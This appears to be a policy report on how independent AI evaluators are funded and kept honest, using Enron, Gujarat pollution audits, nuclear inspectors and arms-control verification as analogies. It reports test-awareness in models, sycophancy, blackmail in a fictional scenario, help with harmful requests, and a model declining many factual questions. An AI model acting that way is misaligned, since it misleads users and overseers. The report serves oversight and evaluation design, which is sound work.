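This method is far from a reliable way to detect deception. The patterns may represent something broader, such as whether a situation seems fictional, and suppressing them may leave other signs of the test intact or affect the model in unrelated ways. An outsider also needs deep access to the model, like the access Goodfire has at OpenAI, to repeat the experiment.

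## Who pays the auditor, from Enron to a field experiment in Gujarat

Boeing pays the employees who approve parts of its designs on the FAA's behalf. A company's financial auditor at least works for a separate firm, but the company chooses and pays that firm. An auditor who objects to the accounts may lose the client, and the investors who rely on the audit can rarely tell how strict it was. AI developers also choose and pay most of their outside evaluators, although some evaluators refuse payment.

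### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company, hid debts and losses in partnerships that it left out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and approved the accounts every year. For 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

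The $25 million audit fee alone gave Andersen a good reason to keep Enron happy, though the consulting fees usually get most of the blame. In February 2001, Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an internal email that Congress later released, they discussed its aggressive accounting and the prospect of fees reaching $100 million a year. They decided to keep it. Soon afterwards, Andersen removed an accounting specialist from the account because Enron had complained about him. He had objected to some of Enron's methods.

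The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, so Andersen could easily have survived without it. The Houston partners who ran the account had much more to lose. An evaluator as large as Accenture could have the same problem if its team inside the lab depends on that one client.

### What Congress changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial software, to the companies they audit. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to another after five years. A committee of independent directors, rather than managers, now hires the auditor. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors and can punish them. Listed companies pay for the PCAOB through a compulsory fee.

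But the audited company still pays its auditor, and the partner who takes over after five years usually comes from the same firm, which wants to keep the client. The main new protection is that someone now checks the auditor's work.

The PCAOB's inspectors examine a selection of each large firm's audits. They record a "Part I.A deficiency" when the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. The table gives the deficiency rates for the "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC).

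| Year of inspection | Big Four audits with a deficiency, among those inspected |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* gives the figures up to 2024, and *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) gives the latest. The last drop is unlikely to be due to chance. At the 2024 rate, inspectors would have found about 50 deficient audits among the roughly 255 they examined in 2025, but they found about 20.

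It is harder to tell whether the audits improved or the inspectors became more lenient. The board's chair, Erica Williams, lost her job in July 2025. Disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 that year, and penalties fell by half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The board and its inspection programme were mostly new by the time the 2025 results came out, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Improvement also sped up as the rate approached zero, when one would expect it to slow, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026).

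Audit firms complained privately about the earlier rise, arguing that inspectors had begun to count minor errors, according to CAalley. Whichever side is right about a particular year, the rate probably depends in part on the inspectors. In 2025 inspectors still found deficiencies in about a third of the audits they examined at two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton. They also faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they selected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

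### The experiment in Gujarat

Sarbanes-Oxley left companies paying their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when that changes too, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential for pollution must hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the regulator, which can fine the plant, close it or cut off its electricity.

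Gujarat's rules were strict on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. The US Congress had declined to make companies change audit firms, even though three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission recommended it. Gujarat's regulator could also strike off an auditor for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

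The sample was all 473 plants that the audit rules covered in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. For two years, 240 plants kept the old system and 233, chosen at random, had a new one:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
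- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the readings again, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took measurements at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did.

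| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more pollution at the plants to which the researchers had assigned them. So the improvement did not come only from the experiment attracting firms that were more honest.

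About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at plants in the new system than at those in the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and there was no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cut their pollution were the worst polluters and many remained above the limit.

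Those plants were the most likely to be punished if an auditor reported their pollution accurately. The regulator threatened closure or ordered a power cut over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was just above the limit. Better audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The bonus for accuracy came a year later. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but this evidence is weaker because the bonus began for every plant in the new system at the same time. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have helped much, since an auditor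 nobody checks could keep the extra money without reporting more accurately. They also caution that two years may be too short to show whether the colleges would eventually collude with the auditors.

### Copying Gujarat in an AI lab

Repeat measurement would be the easiest part to copy. Suppose an evaluator scores the 200 planted actions in a trial of a lab's monitor, and a second organisation rescores a random 40 of them. If the first evaluator had wrongly counted ten misses as catches, the random 40 would include at least one of those errors about 90% of the time. The first evaluator wouldn't know in advance which 40 would be rescored, so it would have good reason to score all 200 carefully.

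This works because each planted action, like a sample of waste water, has a fairly clear right answer. It would work less well for a question such as how much AI has accelerated a lab's research, where METR's estimates varied widely. If an evaluator earned a bonus for agreeing with a second evaluator, both could learn to give the conventional answer.

Random assignment is harder because few organisations can do the work, and each needs time to learn a lab's systems. Duflo and colleagues recognise a similar difficulty in financial auditing and suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor has to learn a client's books. A public body could pick one of three or four qualified evaluators at random for each lab and keep it there for several years. Even with so few candidates, the lab would not be choosing its own evaluator.

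### Six sources of money

| Who provides the money or resources | Who usually chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The lab, in fees | The lab | The evaluator wants the next contract |
| Philanthropic donors | The lab, by deciding whom to admit | Donors may have stakes in AI companies or strong views about AI |
| The lab, in free computing | The lab | The lab can withdraw it |
| A levy on the industry | The fund that collects the levy | Companies may control the fund or stop paying |
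| Insurers | The insurer, or the lab with its approval | Insurers worry mainly about losses they cover |
| The state | A public body, or the lab from an approved list | Political pressure and budget cuts |

Some evaluators think the lab should pay. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks for a fair market fee until the field has something better. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and removes staff with a financial interest from the work. These rules are sensible, but an evaluator can still hope for another contract, which was also part of Andersen's problem. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation but thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long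 term.

METR relies mainly on donations. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, while CNBC puts METR's total contributions for 2024 at $13.6 million. Comparing the two figures somewhat exaggerates METR's growth if donors will pay the $71 million over several years. Donations can also be irregular, and about $17 million of METR's support came from a single initiative (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024).

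*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a levy on leading developers. Each would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or $50 million for a company that spends $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period. This is close to the Gujarat design, but the researchers in Gujarat raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment can't show whether companies would try to influence a fund that they pay for. The PCAOB's compulsory fee is a better model than a voluntary contribution, because a company can't withhold it after a harsh inspection.

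Koivula and Tlaie also want insurers to charge less for developers that pass a credible assessment. An insurer loses money if a flattering report turns out to be wrong, so it has a better reason than the developer to want a strict evaluator. But an AI accident could affect so many people at once that insurers may refuse to cover it, and they have little reason to care about harm for which no court would hold the developer liable. Koivula and Tlaie therefore think this approach also needs strong liability laws.

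Governments already pay for some private evaluation. METR lists Britain's AISI among its supporters and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. In July 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes a role for government-licensed evaluators. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom helped draft it, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep the labs' business. Licensing would help only if the government were willing to revoke licences, because a licensed evaluator could still depend on the lab for its income.

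### Donors and former colleagues

Refusing the labs' money doesn't satisfy every critic. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. For example, METR receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led an investment round in Anthropic in 2021. Bak-Coleman also cites Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight and previously worked for OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy, a charity whose funds support METR. He asks how people would feel if charities tied to BP and Shell paid for oversight of oil companies.

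Bak-Coleman documents connections but does not show that any of them changed a finding. METR has published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, such as its criticism of the August Risk Report. Many of these donors also give because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, which might bias an evaluator towards finding danger more than towards protecting a lab. But his main concern is whether the public can trust the evaluators, and bias in either direction would undermine that trust. METR's own conflict policy uses a similar test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

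METR has some protection against the most direct conflicts of interest. It accepts no donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that she had sold all her OpenAI shares to avoid a real or apparent conflict. When she left OpenAI, she had also signed a non-disparagement agreement, which lawyers later told her was probably unenforceable. It is easier to sell shares than to undo such a promise or set aside old friendships. Disclosure and a second evaluator with different funders are probably more practical than a ban on former lab employees.

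### Dependence without payment

METR could now do without the labs' free computing, at least for work on released models. The credits it used in the OpenAI investigation were worth less than 1% of its new commitments. But it can't buy access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records unless the company agrees.

METR writes that the need for good working relationships affected its report on several developers' internal models in early 2026. That need influenced the project's design, which included a "silent exit option" for companies, and made METR slower to contest redactions. In some cases METR refrained from making an unflattering claim. Doubling METR's budget with donations would not change this, because the companies would still decide whether to take part next time.

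In Gujarat, a plant could not dismiss its assigned auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news did not risk losing the work to a more lenient competitor. Experts the European Commission appoints have similar protection, but auditors under the Illinois law and the embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic do not.

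## Resident inspectors and peer review in nuclear power and banking

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employs resident inspectors and keeps some at every American nuclear plant. A plant's owner can't choose or dismiss them, just as a factory in the Gujarat experiment couldn't dismiss its assigned auditor. Plant owners also inspect one another through an organisation they founded after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Large banks have resident examiners too, and Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to these examiners.

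### Inspectors with an office at the plant

The NRC's predecessor began a trial of resident inspectors in 1974. Twenty were at work by 1978, and every operating site had them by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. In January 2026 the United States had 55 operating plants with 94 reactors, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026).

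Each US nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The agency had about 150 of them in 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They visit the control room, read operators' logbooks and check that the plant has fixed known problems. Their ordinary work also includes witnessing tests of important equipment. Plant employees can take safety concerns straight to the inspectors, but OpenAI's employees can't freely do the same with Apollo.

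A federal regulation (reproduced on FindLaw) requires the plant to give inspectors office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Inspectors must still show identification and follow security and radiation rules. Their access is similar to the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised, except that a nuclear plant is legally required to provide it.

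An inspector who lives near a plant for years may become reluctant to get its staff into trouble. The NRC therefore limits a posting to seven years, discourages inspectors from joining social events with plant employees, and makes them disclose earlier relationships. Inspectors also inspect other sites, which helps them stay objective. But each time an inspector moves to a new posting, the NRC loses some knowledge of the plant. NRC staff had to weigh objectivity against continuity when deciding how long postings should last, at a time when inspectors' experience levels were falling and turnover was rising (NRC, 1997).

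When inspectors find a serious problem, they tell the plant's operators and NRC management, and the agency considers enforcement action. The NRC can order a shutdown, so inspectors don't need the authority to stop a reactor themselves. METR's staff at Anthropic can publish what they find, but they have no agency with that kind of power to report to.

### Bank examiners and the fear of capture

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic justifies the banking comparison by arguing that a large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to notice dangerous risks in time. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank can't refuse examiners, while Anthropic invited METR. However, METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners' ratings are confidential.

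Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks Anthropic's arrangement compares poorly with bank supervision. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks have rotating teams of examiners and decades of examined practice, and says that six people can't audit a leading AI lab. Many nuclear plants have only two or three resident inspectors, so the number alone is not a decisive objection. But those inspectors apply detailed federal rules to equipment that changes slowly, while METR has to work out what to look for as it reads the output of a company that changes its models every few weeks.

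There is some evidence that examiners learn things inside a bank that outsiders can't. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) studied confidential ratings of American bank holding companies from 2005 to 2023. They predicted each rating from earlier ratings, the bank's finances and market data, which explained 70–80% of the variation. Ratings differed more from the prediction when examiners had greater access to private information. However, some examiners were persistently stricter than others, regardless of access. An AI lab's assessment could similarly depend on which evaluator it gets, so it would help if two evaluators separately judged some of the same evidence.

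The more serious worry is regulatory capture, in which regulators and the firms they oversee develop relationships that benefit both and harm the public. Taylor and Wolak (2012) note in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* that a regulator may gain, for example, a lucrative job after leaving government. They suspect capture at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which had the power to object when Citigroup built up hidden risks in 2006 but did not. They acknowledge that they lack hard evidence of this, and the New York Fed may have misjudged the risks.

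Carmen Segarra's dispute with the New York Fed gave the public a rare view of bank examiners at work. The Fed hired her in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, and she concluded that the bank lacked an adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change this finding and dismissed her in May 2012 because she refused. In September 2014, ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts from about 46 hours of recordings she had secretly made, in which Fed staff discussed how hard to push Goldman over a deal.

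The New York Fed rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had based its personnel decisions on performance. A federal judge had dismissed Segarra's lawsuit earlier that year on legal grounds, without deciding whether the Fed had supervised Goldman properly. The recordings support her claim that some colleagues were timid, but they are excerpts and can't establish why the Fed dismissed her.

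If Segarra was right, her superiors were the problem, and rotating the examiners would not have fixed it. Critics have made similar accusations against the NRC. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that campaigns against government misconduct, takes its title from an NRC official's 1987 complaint that the agency had given in to industry pressure. An embedded evaluator at an AI lab could face the same problem if METR's or Apollo's management wanted to keep the lab's goodwill. One protection would be to let any member of the evaluation team attach a dissent to the published report.

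### How nuclear plants inspect one another

The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to obeying stricter government rules. Two months later, in December 1979, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill described INPO's methods in detail in 2011, while considering whether oil companies should copy them.

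INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on the site and another week or two writing and reviewing its findings. It watched staff handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, watched the plant start up or shut down.

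INPO then graded the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40% of plants got a 1, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At an annual meeting, INPO's president privately showed the grades to all the companies' chief executives, and any whose company had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. One chief executive quoted by Taylor and Wolak called this "management by embarrassment".

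INPO originally sent its reports to the whole industry. The political scientist Joseph Rees read dozens of them and concluded that inspectors were softening their language because chief executives feared what the reports might reveal. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and INPO's chief executive later said this led to franker discussions. The chief executive had an interest in saying so, but Rees's reading of the earlier reports supports the claim. An AI evaluator who publishes everything may therefore write more cautiously. METR could reduce this problem by giving Anthropic's board a blunt private report and publishing its conclusions separately, though the public would then have to trust that the published conclusions matched the private report.

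Plant owners also have a financial reason to care about INPO's grades. They insure against damage at their own sites through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company the industry owns jointly. The insurer could read the grades at INPO's office, but not copy them, and it charged well-run plants less. No owner had tried to leave INPO, but one that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably have lost its cover.

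INPO can't legally close a plant, so in serious cases it has relied on the NRC. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan to restart it, INPO assembled a panel of industry figures, which condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Other companies learned to take INPO seriously, but replacing the management had taken more than three years and a government order.

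### "Hostages of each other"

Competing companies don't normally let each other's employees search their premises. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) explains that nuclear companies allowed it because, after Three Mile Island, they realised that another accident anywhere could turn the public against every nuclear plant. Walter McCarthy, who ran Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee".

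Because of this fear, they paid for INPO according to how many reactors they owned, lent it their staff, and let it grade them in front of their peers. They also had to take more interest in safety themselves. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, many utility executives before the accident had treated a nuclear plant much like a coal plant and cared mainly about its output.

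American nuclear plants have become much safer since 1979, with fewer unplanned shutdowns and lower radiation exposure for workers. It is hard to know how much INPO contributed. The NRC tightened its own oversight after the accident, and Taylor and Wolak also mention that fewer, more experienced companies came to own the plants and that new pricing rules rewarded reliable operation. INPO had no comparison group like the one in Gujarat, because every American company with a nuclear plant joined. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised some of INPO's inspections as not rigorous enough and asked whether industry funding compromises its impartiality.

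The government is now relying more heavily on the industry's own oversight. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* announces changes that will cut routine inspection hours by 38%, which the agency justifies partly by the plants' improved performance. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has cited the industry's strong safety culture as a reason for fewer inspections. But the Peach Bottom case suggests that INPO gets some of its influence from the NRC, so a weaker NRC could make INPO less effective too.

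The shared fear may also be weakening, since founders in 2026 may not remember the Three Mile Island accident. INPO membership is voluntary. Several nuclear startups are reluctant to join, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

AI companies have tried something like peer review at least once. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models in June and early July 2025 and published the results on 27 August. They used the models through an API, which lets outside software send questions to a model, and each company relaxed some of its safety filters for the other. Neither sent staff to inspect the other's offices or records.

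| | Anthropic testing OpenAI's models | OpenAI testing Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Access to the models' reasoning | No | Yes |
| Favourable findings | o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Claude or better overall | Claude was very good at keeping to a developer's instructions when users tried to override them |
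| Unfavourable findings | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks | Claude resisted some attempts to bypass its safeguards less well than o3 and o4-mini, and declined up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy |

Anthropic's report, by Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), found no severely misaligned model from either company. But all the models showed some sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), though Anthropic thought o3 was less sycophantic than the others. All of them also sometimes encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional, especially Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. In a separate Anthropic test that used a fictional scenario, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of attempts and o4-mini in 1%.

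Both companies published results that favoured their competitor, which is mildly reassuring about their honesty. They exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. Each may have held back, however, because it knew the other was about to publish a report on its models. INPO's early reports show that reviewers can be polite for similar reasons, but nothing in the two companies' accounts shows that either company held back.

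The tests did not compare the models fairly. Anthropic ran many of them with software it had designed for Claude, which almost certainly caused the clear tool-use mistakes that GPT-4o and o3 made in about 6% of all transcripts. A Claude model also scored many of the conversations, although it usually didn't know which model it was judging. OpenAI found errors in its automatic scoring too, and in one test Claude's result matched o3's after OpenAI accounted for them. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

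OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models could still reveal weaknesses that a company's own tests had missed. Bowman and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had learned about limitations in its models from OpenAI's results. But neither company examined the other's unreleased models, training or internal monitoring, so the exercise covered much less than an INPO inspection.

OpenAI's report discussed how to make "future iterations" of the joint tests easier. Anthropic was less enthusiastic and expected such close cooperation to remain a small part of its safety testing, because it takes a lot of organising and each company knows its own models best. Soon after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

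Anthropic thought publishing its tests would work better on a large scale. In October 2025 it released Petri, a free set of tests that anyone can run on any language model. Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every new Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A competitor with access to a model can now run these tests on it without negotiating an agreement. But a developer can also adjust its model to do well on a public test.

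### Would peer review work for AI companies?

AI companies partly share a reputation. Executives from six of them signed the accord at the White House in September 2026, after incidents that involved only some of the six. But California sued OpenAI alone over the Hugging Face attack, and a customer who loses confidence in OpenAI can switch to Anthropic. Taylor and Wolak argue that banks, unlike nuclear companies, don't police each other because the economy can't manage without banks, whereas it can get electricity from sources other than nuclear plants. If businesses come to depend on AI as they do on banking, AI companies will have less reason to fear that one company's accident could close them all.

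The United States has no equivalent of the NRC for AI. NPR reported that the White House document signalled no government regulation for now. A case from finance shows the risk of voluntary oversight without a strong regulator behind it. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) started a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated the danger of falling house prices. A peer review body for AI could report serious problems to the European Commission, which can restrict a model, but companies might then be less open with their reviewers.

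Setting common standards is another difficulty. INPO's inspectors could move between plants because they judged similar equipment and jobs. AI companies use different software and tests, as the trouble with tool use in 2025 showed. The standards could start with practices that most companies need, such as isolating dangerous tests from the internet and checking that monitors work.

Rivalry is probably the greatest obstacle. The nuclear companies that founded INPO mostly sold electricity at regulated prices, so a visitor from another plant could not easily use what he saw to take their customers. Even in that industry, Taylor and Wolak worried about competition's effect on safety. In Texas in 2011, the market price of electricity reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour, about 200 times a nuclear plant's production cost, which gave owners a strong reason to postpone shutdowns for repairs.

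AI companies compete much more directly than nuclear operators do. Anthropic generally withholds the design of its models even from METR, because METR's staff may also work with other companies. It is very unlikely to let an OpenAI engineer spend two weeks reading its training records. The labs would more readily accept a permanent organisation with its own staff, paid well enough to compete with lab salaries, than inspectors on loan from rivals. They could also set up a private website like INPO's, which describes problems at one plant to all the others without naming the plant. With so few large AI companies, though, readers could often guess which one had the problem.

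Cooperation may also raise antitrust concerns, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill thought oil executives would want assurances that nobody could later use their joint safety work as evidence of an antitrust violation, and AI companies would probably want the same. An agreement to share accident reports should be easier to defend than an agreement to delay new models until all of them pass a test, because the delay would directly limit what customers can buy.

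## Witnesses between rival states, from nuclear tests to AI

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, though they had much more to hide from each other than Anthropic and OpenAI do. On 17 August, seven leading Soviet nuclear scientists watched from a control room in Nevada as the Americans set off a bomb 30 miles away, according to Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons Is More Important Than Ever*. On 14 September, an American team measured a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan.

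The two governments called this the Joint Verification Experiment. The host ran each test, the visitors took their own measurements, and both sides wanted to keep their weapon designs secret. A witnessed AI safety test would have much the same structure.

### The dispute over 150 kilotons

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* in Moscow on 3 July 1974. From 31 March 1976, it banned underground weapon tests larger than 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they were keeping to the limit, but they did not ratify the treaty until 1990.

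The two countries had set themselves a limit they could easily meet. The American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, but his defence secretary insisted on at least 150, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). Both sides also had almost two years to test larger warheads before the limit took effect.

They expected to check on each other mainly with seismometers. An explosion sends waves through the earth, and analysts combine readings from many stations into a single magnitude. They then work out the explosion's size, or yield, from a formula based on earlier explosions of known size:

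magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the site

A and B are constants. The correction is needed because hot rock deep under Nevada weakens the waves, while the rock under Kazakhstan lets them through more easily. When the Americans applied their Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, it gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

In 1977 an American scientific panel agreed that estimates of the size of Soviet tests should be lowered, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet explosion. Lawful tests near the 150-kiloton limit could therefore look illegal, and from 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best available correction, a few Soviet tests still measured above the limit, but van der Vink and Paine write that random error could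 account for all of them.

The Reagan administration wanted to use a different method, CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a second hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration claimed CORRTEX was accurate to within about 30%, compared with a factor of two for seismic estimates.

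CORRTEX also depended on its users' judgement. At a yield of about 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance to the cable could change the estimate by 50 kilotons. In an earlier American test of 62 kilotons, the average estimate was 110 kilotons if analysts used one stretch of the recording, and 60 if they used a slightly shorter one. Specifying the analysis in advance, as drug companies do, leaves less room for such choices.

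Van der Vink and Paine thought seismometers could do as well as CORRTEX if the Soviet Union allowed stations on its territory and disclosed the yields of some past explosions. Both worked for organisations setting up such stations, so they had a stake in the argument. But the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar conclusion in 1988.

They also accuse American officials of promoting CORRTEX to delay a complete ban on testing. CORRTEX works only if the host announces the explosion and lets someone drill beside it, so it can't detect a secret test. An official who had recently left the Pentagon described much the same delaying strategy in print. A government can thus ask for closer inspection partly to avoid a stricter agreement. An AI company could likewise offer to have minor tests witnessed while avoiding questions about major ones.

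### Protecting the host's secrets

A cable so close to a nuclear weapon might pick up more than the yield. According to records in the National Archives, the two sides discussed an "anti-intrusiveness device" in 1988, while preparing for the Nevada test. The verification protocol they later added to the treaty made such devices routine. It also gave both sides several other protections, most of which an AI lab and its witness could adapt.

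| Rule for measuring an explosion | What it protects | Possible equivalent in an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| The host approves a diagram of the visitors' equipment and can reject changes, with written reasons | The host's secrets | The lab reviews the evaluator's software before it runs |
| A device interrupts the signal from the visitors' cables for a set interval | The weapon's design | A filter releases only the agreed outputs |
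| Before the test, both sides put their seals on the recording room whenever the visitors leave it | The measurement | Neither side can change the test computer alone |
| The visitors make two identical copies of the data, and the host chooses which one to keep | Both sides, against hidden or altered data | The lab and the witness keep identical logs |
| The host's staff take the photographs that the visitors ask for | The host's secrets and the visitors' evidence | Lab staff export records while the witness watches |

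The rule on photographs included a short hold point. If a photograph of equipment that the host was about to bury wasn't good enough, the host generally had to retake it before continuing. The visitors could delay each operation for no more than two hours in total. An AI lab might accept a similarly limited right to delay its work more readily than an open-ended right to stop it.

The visitors also did a lot of checking themselves. They could have up to 35 people on site for an ordinary test, and they could survey both holes, collect rock samples and install their own cables. The protocol also guaranteed them practice. If the host held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the visitors could measure two of its largest tests below that size.

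### What the experiment settled

In Nevada, the American method, CORRTEX, showed an apparent violation by the United States. It gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, according to a Washington Post report that van der Vink and Paine cite. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismometers, which American specialists had dismissed as unreliable, gave 140 kilotons.

The State Department declared that the test had complied with the limit, and the chief American negotiator said that "neither we nor the Soviets have a problem with that". He was probably right about the yield. The CORRTEX readings had an error of 30% either way, so they were consistent with yields from about 120 to 210 kilotons. But American officials had been much less forgiving when Soviet tests gave readings above the limit. If an AI lab and its witness agree on a pass mark, they should also agree beforehand on how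 to treat a result too close to call.

The White House was also quick to announce success. Its statement on the day of the second explosion said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and nonintrusive and "should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use" (Reagan Library, 1988). By then, the two sides had hardly had time to study the data from Semipalatinsk.

The experiment produced new information. An American participant told the Los Angeles Times, "We have never seen Soviet yields before" (*Nevada A-Blast Set*). The Soviet Union also provided the yields of five earlier tests, which could help the Americans correct their seismic formula. But outside scientists could not use these figures because the American government refused to publish them, although the Soviets reportedly wanted them published.

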